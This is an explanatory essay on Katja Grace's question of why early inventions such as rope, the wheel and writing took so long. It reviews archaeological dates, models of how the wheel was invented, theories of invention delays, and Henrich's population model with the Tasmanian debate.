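# Katja Grace's "Why did everything take so long?" and the slowness of early invention

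## What did Katja Grace ask, and were the inventions really so late?

People with bodies and brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years, and by many current estimates hundreds of thousands, before anyone built a wheel or wrote a word. In December 2017, the researcher Katja Grace published a short blog post, *Why did everything take so long?*, asking why people apparently as capable as anyone alive today had gone so long without inventions that look easy. Readers offered many answers, which she sorted into a second post a few days later.

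Grace's main work is on artificial intelligence. At the time of her podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, and had surveyed AI researchers about when they expected machines to surpass people. Meteuphoric is her personal blog. She also put both posts on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. According to Gasarch's *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson founded LessWrong in 2009.

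### The two posts

The first post takes about a minute to read. Grace started from the claim that humans have been "behaviorally modern" for about 50,000 years. Archaeologists use the phrase for the planning, symbolism and varied toolmaking that all living human societies show. She then named four inventions that came long afterwards:

- rope, 28,000 years ago
- the wheel, in 4000 BCE at the earliest
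- writing, in 3000 BCE
- woodblock printing, in 200 CE

The dates seemed strange to Grace because she could hardly imagine herself spending a lifetime in the wilderness without wanting something like rope, or wanting it for a whole day without working out how to make some. Yet people had apparently lived without it for "about a thousand lifetimes".

The puzzle is that we imagine early people would have wanted rope and could easily have made it, yet the archaeological record seems to show that they had none for 22,000 years. At least one of these three beliefs must be wrong. The last is the easiest to check, and for rope it is very doubtful.

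Grace closed the first post with some possible explanations. In the follow-up, *Why everything might have taken so long*, she expanded them with suggestions from readers on several sites and grouped the result under ten headings:

- Inventing is harder than it looks: inventions take more ingenuity than hindsight suggests, dead ends use up time, and someone who has never seen rope may never think of wanting it.
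- People fifty thousand years ago were not really behaviorally modern: their brains may have worked less well, or they may have lacked basic concepts, thinking tools such as writing, or even self-awareness.
- Prerequisites: one invention is often useless without another, as chariots are without roads, and the missing pieces can take longer to accumulate than anyone expects.
- Nobody can do much at all: people are bad at almost everything, now as then, and most tasks are far harder than they appear.
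- People were really busy: invention pays off only in the long run, and people with no spare wealth had other things to do, such as eating, mating and dancing.
- Communication and records: either early people had these things and the traces have vanished, or they kept inventing them and the news never traveled beyond a small tribe.
- Social costs: a new device could make its maker look weak, lazy or odd, shame the neighbors, or bring the maker more work.
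- Population: so few people were alive that less thinking took place between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago than in the last hundred years.
- Value: most of these inventions are of little use to a hunter-gatherer, and trying something new can be fatal.
- Orders of invention: people can make the simplest things from materials at hand with modest skill, but each further layer needs full-time craftsmen and needs the layer below it to be common everywhere.

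Grace's list is a collection of hypotheses, not her own theory. She did not rank them, and some rule out others. For example, if early people did have rope, there is no lack of rope to explain.

LessWrong later counted both posts among its essays of 2018, but its archive dates the first to 29 December 2017 and the second to 1 a.m. on 1 January 2018. The second post's address on Meteuphoric carries the date 31 December 2017, probably because of time zones, since 1 a.m. in London is still the previous afternoon in California. LessWrong presumably included the first post in the 2018 collection along with its sequel.

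The follow-up was more popular on LessWrong, with 113 points to the first post's 34. Members of MetaFilter, a community weblog, also discussed it in a thread of 3 January 2018 that used one of Grace's lines as its title, *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018). They added their own hypotheses. One member suggested that inventors kept their best ideas secret within the family, so many inventions died with a single generation.

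The sharpest criticism came from a member called zompist, who found the "not really behaviorally modern" section annoying and "borderline racist" because it amounted to calling hunter-gatherers dumb or too set in their ways. Zompist cited the writer Jared Diamond's stories of helicopter pilots in New Guinea who had grown up in Stone Age villages as a counterexample. Zompist also thought the list had left out lost knowledge: people 50,000 years ago may have known the uses of a thousand plants and the habits of every animal around them, and farmers later forgot most of it. The pilots' example shows that growing up without metal or writing doesn't impair a person's abilities. It is weaker evidence about the brains of people who lived 50,000 years ago, which is a question for genetics and fossils. The objection also doesn't apply to every item under that heading, since lacking a concept or a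 writing system is not a brain defect.

In LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2018, 59 of 430 eligible voters took part, according to *2018 Review*. Neither of Grace's posts made the top 15, but the editors included both in the curiosity volume of *A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2020), a set of five small books. Gasarch, a computer scientist who reviewed the set, retold the puzzle as 44,000 years without a wheel. The puzzle came up again on MetaFilter in March 2024, when a member quoted Grace's opening in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2024), a thread about John Salvatier's essay on the hidden complexity of everyday tasks.

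### Rope

Grace's date for rope, 28,000 years ago, was already open to doubt when she posted it. In the 2018 MetaFilter thread, one commenter traced the figure through Wikipedia to an article on spinning raw fibers, and wondered whether it was the age of twisted thread rather than rope. Another quoted an earlier news report on the archaeologist Bruce Hardy of Kenyon College. Hardy and his colleagues had found plant fibers less than a millimeter long, twisted together, beside stone tools at a site in south-east France where Neanderthals had lived 90,000 years ago. They argued that fibers do not twist together like that in nature.

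A few loose fibers are weak evidence, but in 2020 Hardy's group described a much better specimen in *Scientific Reports*. It was a piece of cord about six millimeters long, stuck to the underside of a stone flake from Abri du Maras, a rock shelter in southern France. Under the microscope, the researchers could see three bundles of fiber, each twisted in one direction, then wound together in the opposite direction. The opposing twists hold cord together because any strand that starts to unwind pulls the others tighter. Microscopy and spectroscopy, which identifies a material by how it scatters light, suggested that the fibers came from the inner bark of a conifer.

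In *Rope*, Recio dates the fragment to about 41,000 to 52,000 years ago. That range comes from the layer of sediment around the flake rather than the cord itself. Martin Cid Magazine puts the fragment at roughly 46,000 years old and stresses that it was made by Neanderthals, "not by us".

The cord is only half a millimeter thick, so it is string, too thin to haul a log. But the hard part of inventing rope is working out how to twist fibers into strands and then ply the strands together, and a person who can do that with thread can do it with thicker bundles.

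The evidence for thicker rope is a piece of mammoth ivory found at Hohle Fels, a cave in south-west Germany. It is about 20 centimeters long and has four holes, each ringed with carefully cut spiral grooves. Nicholas Conard and Veerle Rots argued in *Science Advances* in 2024 that it was a tool for making rope, and put its age at more than 35,000 years. Archaeologists had long taken similar perforated batons for works of art, badges of rank or spear-straighteners. Conard and Rots examined the wear and residues on the ivory, then tested a replica. One person fed plant fiber through each hole while another twisted the strands together behind the tool, and a team of four or five could make five meters of strong rope in about ten minutes. The experiment shows that the tool can make rope, but not that people used it that way. The grooves are consistent with that use, since they guide and comb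 the fibers. The makers were very probably *Homo sapiens*.

So two finds are older than Grace's date, by roughly 7,000 and 18,000 years. Much older rope may well have existed and rotted away. Bacteria and fungi consume plant fiber, hide and sinew within years or decades unless the ground is frozen, waterlogged, very dry or sealed from the air. Stone lasts indefinitely, so an archaeologist digging a camp that was once full of nets, bags and snares will usually find only stone flakes.

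For this reason, the oldest known example of an object gives the latest date at which people can have begun to make it, but no earliest date. The lag between invention and the oldest find is longest for objects that decay or were rare. A commenter under *Why did everything take so long?* passed on a cousin's similar point that people can discover something many times, but it has to catch on widely before anyone has much chance of finding it in the ground.

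Indirect traces go back much further. According to *Meet the Ancient Technologists Who Changed Everything*, the oldest beads are 140,000-year-old pierced snail shells from Morocco, which their makers strung on a cord. Sapiens reports that microscopic scratches on stone axes from Central Africa show people were binding them to wooden handles 270,000 years ago. Neither proves that anyone had learned to twist fiber, because the beads could have hung on strips of sinew, and the axes could have been bound with sinew or hide.

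But Grace thought she would want "something like rope", and a length of sinew fits that description. If these inferences are right, people wanted to tie things together and soon found ways to do it, much as she imagined she would have.

### The wheel and writing

There has been no comparable revision for the wheel. *What innovations changed the human world for ever* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) dates its origin to the mid-fourth millennium BCE, about 500 years later than Grace did. Archaeologists still debate, sometimes vigorously, where and exactly when it was invented. Wood rots too, and the oldest wooden wheel yet found, from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia, is a little over 5,000 years old and survived because the bog kept air away from it.

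But decay explains the lack of early wheels less well than the lack of early rope. Wheeled vehicles leave ruts, and the people who had them drew them on pots and modeled them in clay. Such evidence appears across Europe and the Near East within a few centuries of 3500 BCE and is missing before then. It is hard to believe that whole societies used carts for thousands of years and left no sign of it, though someone may have made a rolling toy in 20,000 BCE that nobody will ever find.

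The date for writing is the most secure of the three. Van Tine notes in *Prehistory* that systems of writing are less than six thousand years old. The earliest known tablets, from Uruk in southern Iraq, date to between about 3400 and 3200 BCE, so Grace's figure was a few centuries too late. These tablets are clay, which survives very well. Earlier people could have kept records on bark or hide, and notched bones tens of thousands of years old suggest that some of them kept tallies, but there is no sign of an earlier script that could record speech.

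### When should the clock start?

Each of Grace's gaps also depends on its starting point, which archaeologists disagree about more than they do about the inventions. Her 50,000 years belongs to a model called the Upper Paleolithic Revolution. *Behavioral modernity* describes this as the view that people had modern anatomy long before they had modern minds or behavior, and that the change came about 50,000 years ago and led to their spread from Africa into Europe and Asia. The model appeals partly because the finds do become richer around then. Many researchers still see the spread of sophisticated objects between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago as a turning point.

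Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the model in a 2000 paper called "The revolution that wasn't". They argued that archaeologists had mistaken a change in Europe for a change in humans generally. Modern humans brought an already developed culture to Europe, so it seems to appear there suddenly. In Africa the same elements, including blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange, appear one at a time over a much longer period. One example raised on MetaFilter is the 100,000-year-old pigment workshop at Blombos Cave in South Africa.

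American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011) goes further and rejects the idea that people who looked modern came first and people who behaved like us came later. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence in 2023 and found that innovations appeared in one region, lasted for a while, and were absent in another. This pattern fits neither a single threshold nor the steady accumulation that McBrearty and Brooks had described. They concluded that it does not correspond to any change in the brain, and that the idea of "modernity" as a package of traits is obsolete.

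Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. The Conversation's *When did we become fully human* estimates that the ancestors of all living people lived 260,000 to 350,000 years ago. People everywhere make art, sing, dance and decorate their bodies, and the simplest explanation is that we all inherited the capacity for these things from those ancestors. This infers the abilities of ancient people from those of living people, and habits can also spread by imitation. But a late genetic change in one population would have had to spread to every other population, which seems unlikely in 50,000 years.

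Some of the revised dates lengthen the delay before these inventions, and others shorten it. The table gives all dates in years before the present and uses 300,000 years ago as a round figure for the first *Homo sapiens*.

| Invention | Grace's date | Current evidence | Gap from 50,000, Grace's dates | Gap from 50,000, current dates | Gap from 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cord (Abri du Maras, Neanderthal) | 28,000 | about 46,000 (41,000–52,000) | 22,000 | about 4,000 (0–9,000) | about 254,000 |
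| Rope (Hohle Fels tool) | 28,000 | more than 35,000 | 22,000 | under 15,000 | under 265,000 |
| Cord inferred from beads | 28,000 | 140,000 | 22,000 | none | 160,000 |
| Wheel | 6,000 | about 5,500 | 44,000 | about 44,500 | about 294,500 |
| Writing | 5,000 | about 5,300 | 45,000 | about 44,700 | about 294,700 |

Grace's "about a thousand lifetimes" does not fit her own dates. A thousand lifetimes in 22,000 years would last only 22 years each. At 70 years per lifetime, the figure is 314. She may have divided the full 50,000 years by 50. The error matters little, since three hundred lifetimes is still a very long time to go without rope, but the cord from Abri du Maras reduces the number to fewer than 60, and possibly to zero.

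On Grace's timescale, rope is mostly no longer a puzzle, unless we count only directly dated rope made by *Homo sapiens*. The earliest known dates for the wheel and writing have hardly changed.

Starting the clock with the first *Homo sapiens* makes the waits longer. The wait for the wheel grows more than sixfold, to some 4,200 lifetimes of 70 years, and even cord has a gap of 160,000 years if the Moroccan beads mark its beginning. It is difficult to accept the beads and bound axes as early evidence of cord without also accepting the longer waits, because they are among the reasons for thinking that people had minds like ours so early. The cord gap could still be mostly due to older cord having rotted away, but rot can't explain most of the gap for the wheel.

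These figures are upper limits on the waiting time, which is how long it took someone to make an invention once it was both feasible and useful. For cord, the figure and the waiting time are nearly the same, since cord takes only plants and a pair of hands, and foragers always have things to tie. For the wheel and writing, the waiting time can be much shorter than the figure, because a band of foragers with no roads, draft animals or stores of grain to count had little to gain from either.

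## Were simple inventions harder or less useful than they look?

Grace gives her own hunch under the last heading of *Why everything might have taken so long*, on orders of invention. She thought people should have made first-order inventions, which need only nearby materials and modest skill, sooner than they did. But she allowed that they may have quickly become very good at these and then got stuck, because higher-order inventions depend on earlier ones and on full-time craftsmen, whom nobody could support for a very long time.

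The early finds of cord fit the second possibility. Cord is one of the clearest examples of a first-order invention, and people made it long before the date Grace gives. Making a wheel takes much more than the plants and hands needed to make cord. The hardest cases to explain are inventions that came late even though their ingredients had long been common.

### Easy to learn, hard to invent

Knitting is one of these. A child can learn it with yarn and two sticks, and people had both for thousands of years. They also had a motive, since making clothes from scratch took so much of their time and knitted cloth stretches in a way that woven cloth doesn't. Yet the Greeks and Romans could not knit, according to Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Fiber arts, mysterious dodecahedrons, and waiting on "Eureka!"* (2022).

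The oldest known pieces of knitting are two narrow striped tubes from Egypt, described in a follow-up post, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Who invented knitting?* (2023). Carbon dating puts one at 425–594 CE, and people think it was a belt. The next known knitted cloth is a group of Egyptian socks from some five hundred years later. Older knitting may have rotted away, though ice and bogs have preserved much older textiles of other kinds, and ancient pictures show spinning and weaving.

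The knitting that somebody had to invent was harder than the kind a child learns. The early pieces are tubes, which take four needles or a ring of pegs, and the two-stick method for flat cloth needs an extra stitch. The first product also offered little that was new, because leather, rope and woven belts were already plentiful. The blogger tentatively suggests that knitting is so complicated that it took thousands of years, and a place where people experimented a lot with fiber, for someone to find the whole series of steps. This is a guess, but inventing does differ from learning, because an inventor has to find the steps without already knowing, as a learner does, that they work.

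Grace made the same point by linking to *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, in which Salvatier describes building basement stairs. Cutting the boards is harder than one would expect from looking at stairs, which seem to be just two long boards with steps between them.

Even a purely mental step can take centuries. Around 300 BCE Zenodotus, the first known head of the Library of Alexandria, put lists in order by first letter. The next known step, using the second letter as well, took another 500 years. Eukaryote Writes Blog roughly estimates how rare the idea was. With about 200 million people alive at any time, and ten 50-year lifetimes in the interval, some 2 billion people lived through it (the post gives 20 billion by mistake). If one in a thousand of them had enough books to care, then one in 2 million such people had the idea. The one in a thousand is a guess, and the owner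 of a small library can manage with first letters alone.

Perhaps people never thought to look for improvements. Grace suggested that people, like other animals, mostly choose among options they already recognize, and that new ones tend to arrive by accident. In *Is innovation in human nature*, the historian Anton Howes goes further, arguing that people innovate because they got the idea of innovating from someone else, and that most people in history never did. He gives the example of a conference with hundreds of attendees where the name tags kept flipping over, and he found that only one person had also written their name on the back.

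The name tags are weak evidence, since the others may have noticed the problem and not cared. A reader of the essay quoted better figures from the psychologists William von Hippel and Thomas Suddendorf. In a British study, 6 percent of people said they had modified or invented a product in the past three years, and in Japan the share was 3.7 percent. Even at a tenth of the British rate, a band with 50 adults would have produced a tinkerer about every ten years. A shortage of tinkerers therefore can't explain a delay of many thousands of years unless the invention was also hard to come up with or not very useful.

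### What was it worth to a forager?

In the MetaFilter thread *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now*, one member argued that nobody was going to invent ropes, wheels or writing unless they solved a problem people had.

This explanation works well for writing, since members of a small band have no taxes to collect and can ask each other what they remember. It works less well for rope, though foragers may have needed twisted fiber less than Grace imagined. A strip of sinew or a tough vine can do many of the same jobs. Crude substitutes like these reduce the value of the better invention, as Grace points out, and sledges likewise made wheels less valuable.

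Trying something new can be fatal, but some inventions are safer to try than others. An untested boat may drown its maker, while a new way of twisting bark into cord takes only an evening to try, and the maker can test the cord on a bundle of firewood before trusting it on a cliff. Risk may well have slowed changes in food and travel, but it's hard to see how it could have held up cord or knitting.

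Lack of time is a more complicated explanation. Grace described a poverty trap, in which people need spare wealth before they can spend time inventing. The MetaFilter members disagreed about whether early people were poor in this sense, though both sides could be right about different places. One member thought that most tribes used nearly all their labor to survive. Another pointed to heaps of shells that grew for thousands of years, and asked why people with decent weather, fresh water and a little oyster farm would bother to innovate.

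Foragers who pierced shells for beads and carved spiral grooves into ivory clearly had some free time, but they could not easily feed a specialist for years while he learned a trade such as casting copper. Lack of wealth therefore explains the slow arrival of higher-order inventions much better than that of first-order ones.

### The wheel

The idea of a disc turning with a stick through its middle is far older than the cart. Yashuv and Grosman (2024), in *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies*, studied 113 pebbles with finished or unfinished holes from a village near the Sea of Galilee. Nearly every finished hole runs through the pebble's center of mass, and most are three to four millimeters wide at their narrowest. From the pebbles' shape, weight and holes, they concluded that most were probably spindle whorls, small weights that keep a stick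 spinning while someone draws out fiber into yarn. They did not examine the pebbles for wear, so they based the identification on form and on a trial showing that such pebbles can be used to spin yarn.

If they are right, people had a wheel on an axle some 6,500 years before the first known vehicles. But a spindle whorl carries no load, and the hard part of making a cart is joining a stationary platform to a turning cylinder.

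In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the anthropologist David Anthony explains why fitting a wheel to an axle is hard. The ends of the axle and the holes in the wheels have to be almost perfectly round and smooth. The axle has to fit snugly, but loosely enough for the wheels to turn. A thick axle creates too much friction and a thin one breaks, so the first builders made narrow wagons, which could use a short, fairly thin axle. Anthony thinks the difficulty of the carpentry delayed the invention, because cast copper chisels and gouges became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BCE. He also thinks nobody could have developed the wheel in stages, since a partly working version would have been useless.

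Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, propose that the wheel developed in stages, each useful in itself. At first, people moved a load on loose logs and had to keep carrying the logs round to the front. This was nearly impossible in a narrow mine tunnel, so miners cut sockets into the underside of the ore box to make the rollers travel with it. They then cut grooves in the rollers, which could hold grease, and widened the grooves until the middle of each roller became an axle. The result was a wheelset, in which the axle and both wheels turn as one piece. Wheels that spin separately on a fixed axle came perhaps 500 years later.

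The mechanics show why each stage would have paid. For a cart of weight *W*, the force needed to keep it rolling is

*P* = *Wμk* / √(1 + *μ*²(1 − *k*²))

where *μ* is the coefficient of friction in the socket and *k* is the radius of the axle divided by the radius of the wheel. For a plain roller *k* is 1, so the force is just *μW*, the same as for a sledge on an equally slippery surface. The advantage at this stage is that a miner can smooth and grease a socket, but not a tunnel floor. After that, any thinning of the middle helps. For a 100-kilogram cart with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the force falls from about 294 newtons with a plain roller to 142 when the axle is half as wide as the wheel, and to 28 when it is a tenth as wide.

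Alacoque and colleagues then used a computer program to search for a better roller. It divided the space into more than a million small cubes of wood or air and adjusted them step by step to reduce both the pushing force and the bending of the wood. It started with a solid roller. Two grooves appeared and deepened, the middle narrowed to an axle, and after 776 steps the roller had become a wheelset.

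The simulation is little evidence that anyone took the path it found, because the researchers worked backwards. They took the wheelset as given and looked for a starting shape, a goal and a set of conditions that would lead to it. They gave the wood the properties of spruce and allowed only shapes that a lathe could turn. They also put ground only beneath the outer parts of the roller, which largely determines where the wheels end up. The simulation does show that a path of small improvements exists, which is enough to answer Anthony's claim that there could not be one.

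The evidence for this is archaeological. The Boleráz people of the Carpathian region left more than 150 clay drinking mugs in the shape of four-wheeled wagons, dating from about 3600 BCE. The mugs have wheelsets, some have sides that look like basketry, and none has a yoke or harness. These features would suit small ore carts that miners pushed by hand. However, a potter could easily have left off the harness, and Alacoque and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of rollers in the region. The oldest surviving wheel, from the Ljubljana Marshes, has a square hole, so it turned together with its axle. This suggests that the simpler design, which didn't need the precise round holes that Anthony described, came first.

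A mine would also solve Grace's problem of chariots and roads. Rollers work only on flat, firm, level and straight ground, according to Georgia Tech, where one of the three researchers works. Miners had to dig and level their tunnels anyway, so they had a road before anyone had a cart. A wheelset turns corners badly, but that hardly mattered on straight track.

Mesoamerica is the best test of whether having an idea was enough for people to put it to practical use, because people there knew about wheels but made no carts that we know of. Artisans in Veracruz, on the Gulf coast of Mexico, made clay animals that rolled on wheels, such as Princeton University Art Museum's *Wheeled feline*, a small cat from 600–900 CE. The museum describes these figures as the only evidence of wheels in Mesoamerica. They may have been toys, but Cabinet's *Wheeled Animal Effigies in Mesoamerica* (2013) reports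 that scholars now favor a ritual use, because people buried them carefully in offerings when building mounds.

The usual explanations are rugged land and a lack of horses or oxen. Diehl and Mandeville (1987), in *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica*, say more generally that cities and empires there didn't need wheels. The lack of animals probably matters a lot, since an ox can pull several times what it can carry, but it isn't the whole answer. If Boleráz miners pushed their carts by hand, Mesoamericans could have done the same, and the Maya had long, straight, paved causeways to push them on. Anthony's point about tools may explain the rest. A potter can shape a wheel from clay, but Mesoamerican carpenters mostly used stone tools and would have struggled to make a wooden wheel that could bear a load.

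Western Asia and Europe did not have all the prerequisites for the wheel until after 4000 BCE. If copper chisels were the last of these, people then took about 500 years to invent the wheel, rather than the 44,000 in Grace's post.

### When should a delay surprise us?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, explains how to measure an invention's delay in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* He counts only from when the invention was technically possible and had a market. Technical possibility may require scientific knowledge, components, materials or manufacturing methods. Having a market means that someone can make the invention at a price people will pay.

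Even then, Crawford expects a wait, because somebody has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. He treats this as a random process that speeds up with more researchers, better communication, a bigger market and fewer taboos. In his judgment, a gap of years is normal for a recent invention, decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier, so by that standard 500 years for the wheel is unremarkable.

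Crawford once thought flag signaling at sea was a real anomaly, because it looks simple and navies badly needed it, yet they had no such system until the late 1700s. He changed his mind when he learned that sailors couldn't make out the flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes.

Small details can matter just as much. In another essay on his site, *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Crawford discusses the spinning steam device that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century, which some people take as proof that the Romans could have had steam power. One analysis he cites found that James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times the torque of Hero's device. Crawford had also described the bicycle's first ancestor as a wood and iron machine that people could have built in antiquity, but a reader then told him that it reportedly had brass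 ball bearings.

His rule is therefore strict. Anyone who says that an invention could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and process.

### Is there low-hanging fruit left?

Some people conclude from these delays that valuable, easy inventions can go unnoticed for centuries, so there must be many waiting for us now. Others conclude that the inventions were never easy and only look that way in hindsight.

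The flying shuttle illustrates the first lesson. Weavers used to pass the shuttle, which carries the cross-thread, from hand to hand. In 1733 John Kay added a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and a string with a handle to jerk it across quickly. Howes argues in *Is innovation in human nature* that this took only wood and string, and no science or special skill, yet weaving had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. He quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of skilled workers had woven for more than five thousand years without such an improvement.

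Five thousand years is too long an estimate of the delay. The device suits a loom with pedals, which leaves the weaver's hands free, and such looms reached Europe only around the eleventh century. Counted from then, the delay was still some seven hundred years.

The electronic computer supports the second lesson. Several people tried to build fast calculating machines before anyone made a practical one. The Harvard Mark I, which used electromechanical switches, worked but was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and multiplied more than 2,000 times faster. Crawford calls this kind of history the "gold standard" for showing that a prerequisite was missing, because demand was strong, earlier attempts had fallen measurably short, and a new component made up the difference. He concludes that nobody could have built a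 practical computer before the invention of the vacuum tube amplifier in 1907.

Howes mentions no earlier versions of the flying shuttle that failed for lack of a part, and Kay used nothing new. His competitors pirated the design immediately, which shows that ordinary workshops could make it and that it was worth having.

The delay may still have a social explanation. The flying shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labor, and angry weavers drove Kay out of the country. Crawford's model includes such taboos. He has written that he can't immediately think of a gap the model fails to explain, although he had earlier named the flying shuttle as one of the more compelling gaps in his essay on evidence. A reader of The Roots of Progress objected that a model that includes social context can explain any delay. That seems right, unless someone can show that weavers had the idea earlier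 and suppressed it, or that places without such resistance got the shuttle sooner.

So at least one valuable improvement was probably within reach of a whole trade for centuries, but that doesn't mean there are many more. People collect stories of late inventions because they are striking, but don't collect stories of inventions that arrived on time, so we can't tell from these stories how common long delays are. *No True Scotland*, an essay on what premodern technology can teach us about the future, argues that unusual cases show there are more workable paths than we would naively assume. But those paths aren't necessarily better than the ones people took.

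There are also far more professional inventors now than in Kay's time, and they compete for the obvious opportunities in large industries. The opportunities they leave are more likely to be in neglected fields, or in things that buyers have dismissed. According to a quotation in *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now*, when Bernard Sadow offered a suitcase on wheels to New York's department stores, every one of them told him he was crazy.

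## Did small, scattered populations hold invention back?

One suggestion on Grace's list is that less thinking took place between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago than in the last hundred years, because so few people were alive. Someone with a new idea 40,000 years ago may also have met only a few hundred people in a lifetime, whereas Bernard Sadow had a whole city of buyers to approach with his wheeled suitcase.

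### Counting person-years

We can check this roughly by counting person-years, each of which is one person living for one year. Nobody knows how many people lived in the Paleolithic. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated in 1960 that there were about 3.3 million some 25,000 years ago, and a range of 1 to 5 million allows for a good deal of error. Over 22,000 years, that range gives 22 to 110 billion person-years, and Deevey's figure gives 73 billion. In the century before Grace's post, the world's population grew from just under 2 billion to about 7.5 billion, which gives roughly 400 billion person-years. So Grace was right that the century had more person-years, by a factor of somewhere between four and eighteen.

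But 73 billion person-years is still a lot, about what the world's present population lives through in nine years. If all of us had to go without string for nine years, somebody would very likely try twisting some fibers together.

If half of these people were adults, and those adults modified things at a tenth of the rate in the British survey of home inventors, they made about 70 million modifications. A shortage of thinking could still delay an invention that needs a very unlikely idea or a long series of steps, but it could not delay one as simple as cord.

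The total is also misleading because these people lived in small, separate groups, and each group could build only on what it knew. In *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, Crawford imagines that Stone Age people invented better tools many times and then lost them because someone failed to teach the next generation or the whole tribe died out. If so, people may have had plenty of ideas but struggled to preserve them.

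### Building on earlier work

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could work out alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human* (2025) describes the "ratchet effect" this requires, in which each generation keeps earlier improvements and adds to them.

The ratchet seems to be very old. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in 62 stone toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. To estimate how complex a tool could become without cumulative culture, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of inexperienced human stoneworkers, and experiments with random flaking, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*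 (2024).

Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had only two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years they reached seven. After about 600,000 years ago some had as many as 18, clearly more than the comparisons could account for. People may have built up knowledge of plants or woodworking even earlier, since that would leave little trace. Either way, the ratchet was working long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so its absence can't have held people back 50,000 years ago.

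There is also evidence that the simplest skills were hard to lose. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked stone. They found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. This doesn't rule out local losses like those Crawford imagines, since one group could have lost the skill while another kept it.

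### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a reason why a small population might lose its hard skills but keep its easy ones. His model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) starts with *N* people who differ in some skill, such as making nets. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.

Most learners do worse than the expert. The most common result falls short by an amount *α*, which is large when a skill is hard to copy. The parameter *β* measures how widely results vary. Occasionally, through luck or experiment, a learner surpasses the expert.

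Two things then change the average skill of the population:

- Learners copy the best person instead of an average one. With the bell-like distribution that Henrich uses, the best of *N* people is on average *β* ln *N* above the mean, so this raises the average by that amount.
- Copying is imperfect, which changes the average by −*α* + 0.577*β*. The second term is there because the distribution has a long upper tail, so the mean result is a little better than the most common one.

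Adding the two gives Henrich's equation for the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this is zero. Solving for *N* gives the critical population:

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

Below *N*\*, skill decays. For example, if *α* is 8 and *β* is 1, the critical population is about 1,670 learners. A population of 4,000 gains 0.87 units of skill per generation, while one of 1,000 loses 0.52. An easier skill with an *α* of 5 needs only about 83 learners, so it would improve in both populations.

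Population has a weaker effect than one might expect because the equation uses the logarithm of *N*. Raising *α*/*β* by one multiplies the critical population by 2.7.

The model could also explain Grace's puzzle. Gifted people in a small population may reinvent a hard skill repeatedly, but each time it decays before it becomes common enough for archaeologists to find. A long absence of cord is less likely under this model, because a skill as easy to copy as cord-making can survive among very few people.

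### Did the Tasmanians lose their tools?

Henrich's main example is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived on the island. Henrich estimated that each skill had about 1,000 learners, leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts.

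By his account the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had most of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had no bone tools, nets, fishhooks, spear-throwers or fitted winter clothing. They had certainly once had bone tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones vanish at around the same time. Stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

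Henrich doubted that climate could explain this. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place with similar food, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. There were at least twice as many of them, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, dispute most of this account. They point out that no Aboriginal toolkit that anyone has counted contains hundreds of tools:

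| Group | Tools | Tool parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwi | 10 | 16 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 15 | 34 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

They conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but were not outliers. The figures correct Henrich's "hundreds" but don't count against his theory. The Tiwi were about 5,500 islanders who had little contact with the mainland, so the two groups with the simplest tools, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi, were both small and isolated, though four groups are too few to settle the matter.

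The critics have a better argument about the bone tools. The only bone tools the Tasmanians definitely stopped making were bone points, which a person can make just by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make, whereas Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. Perhaps the Tasmanians stopped needing bone points, which they may have used to make clothing, for example.

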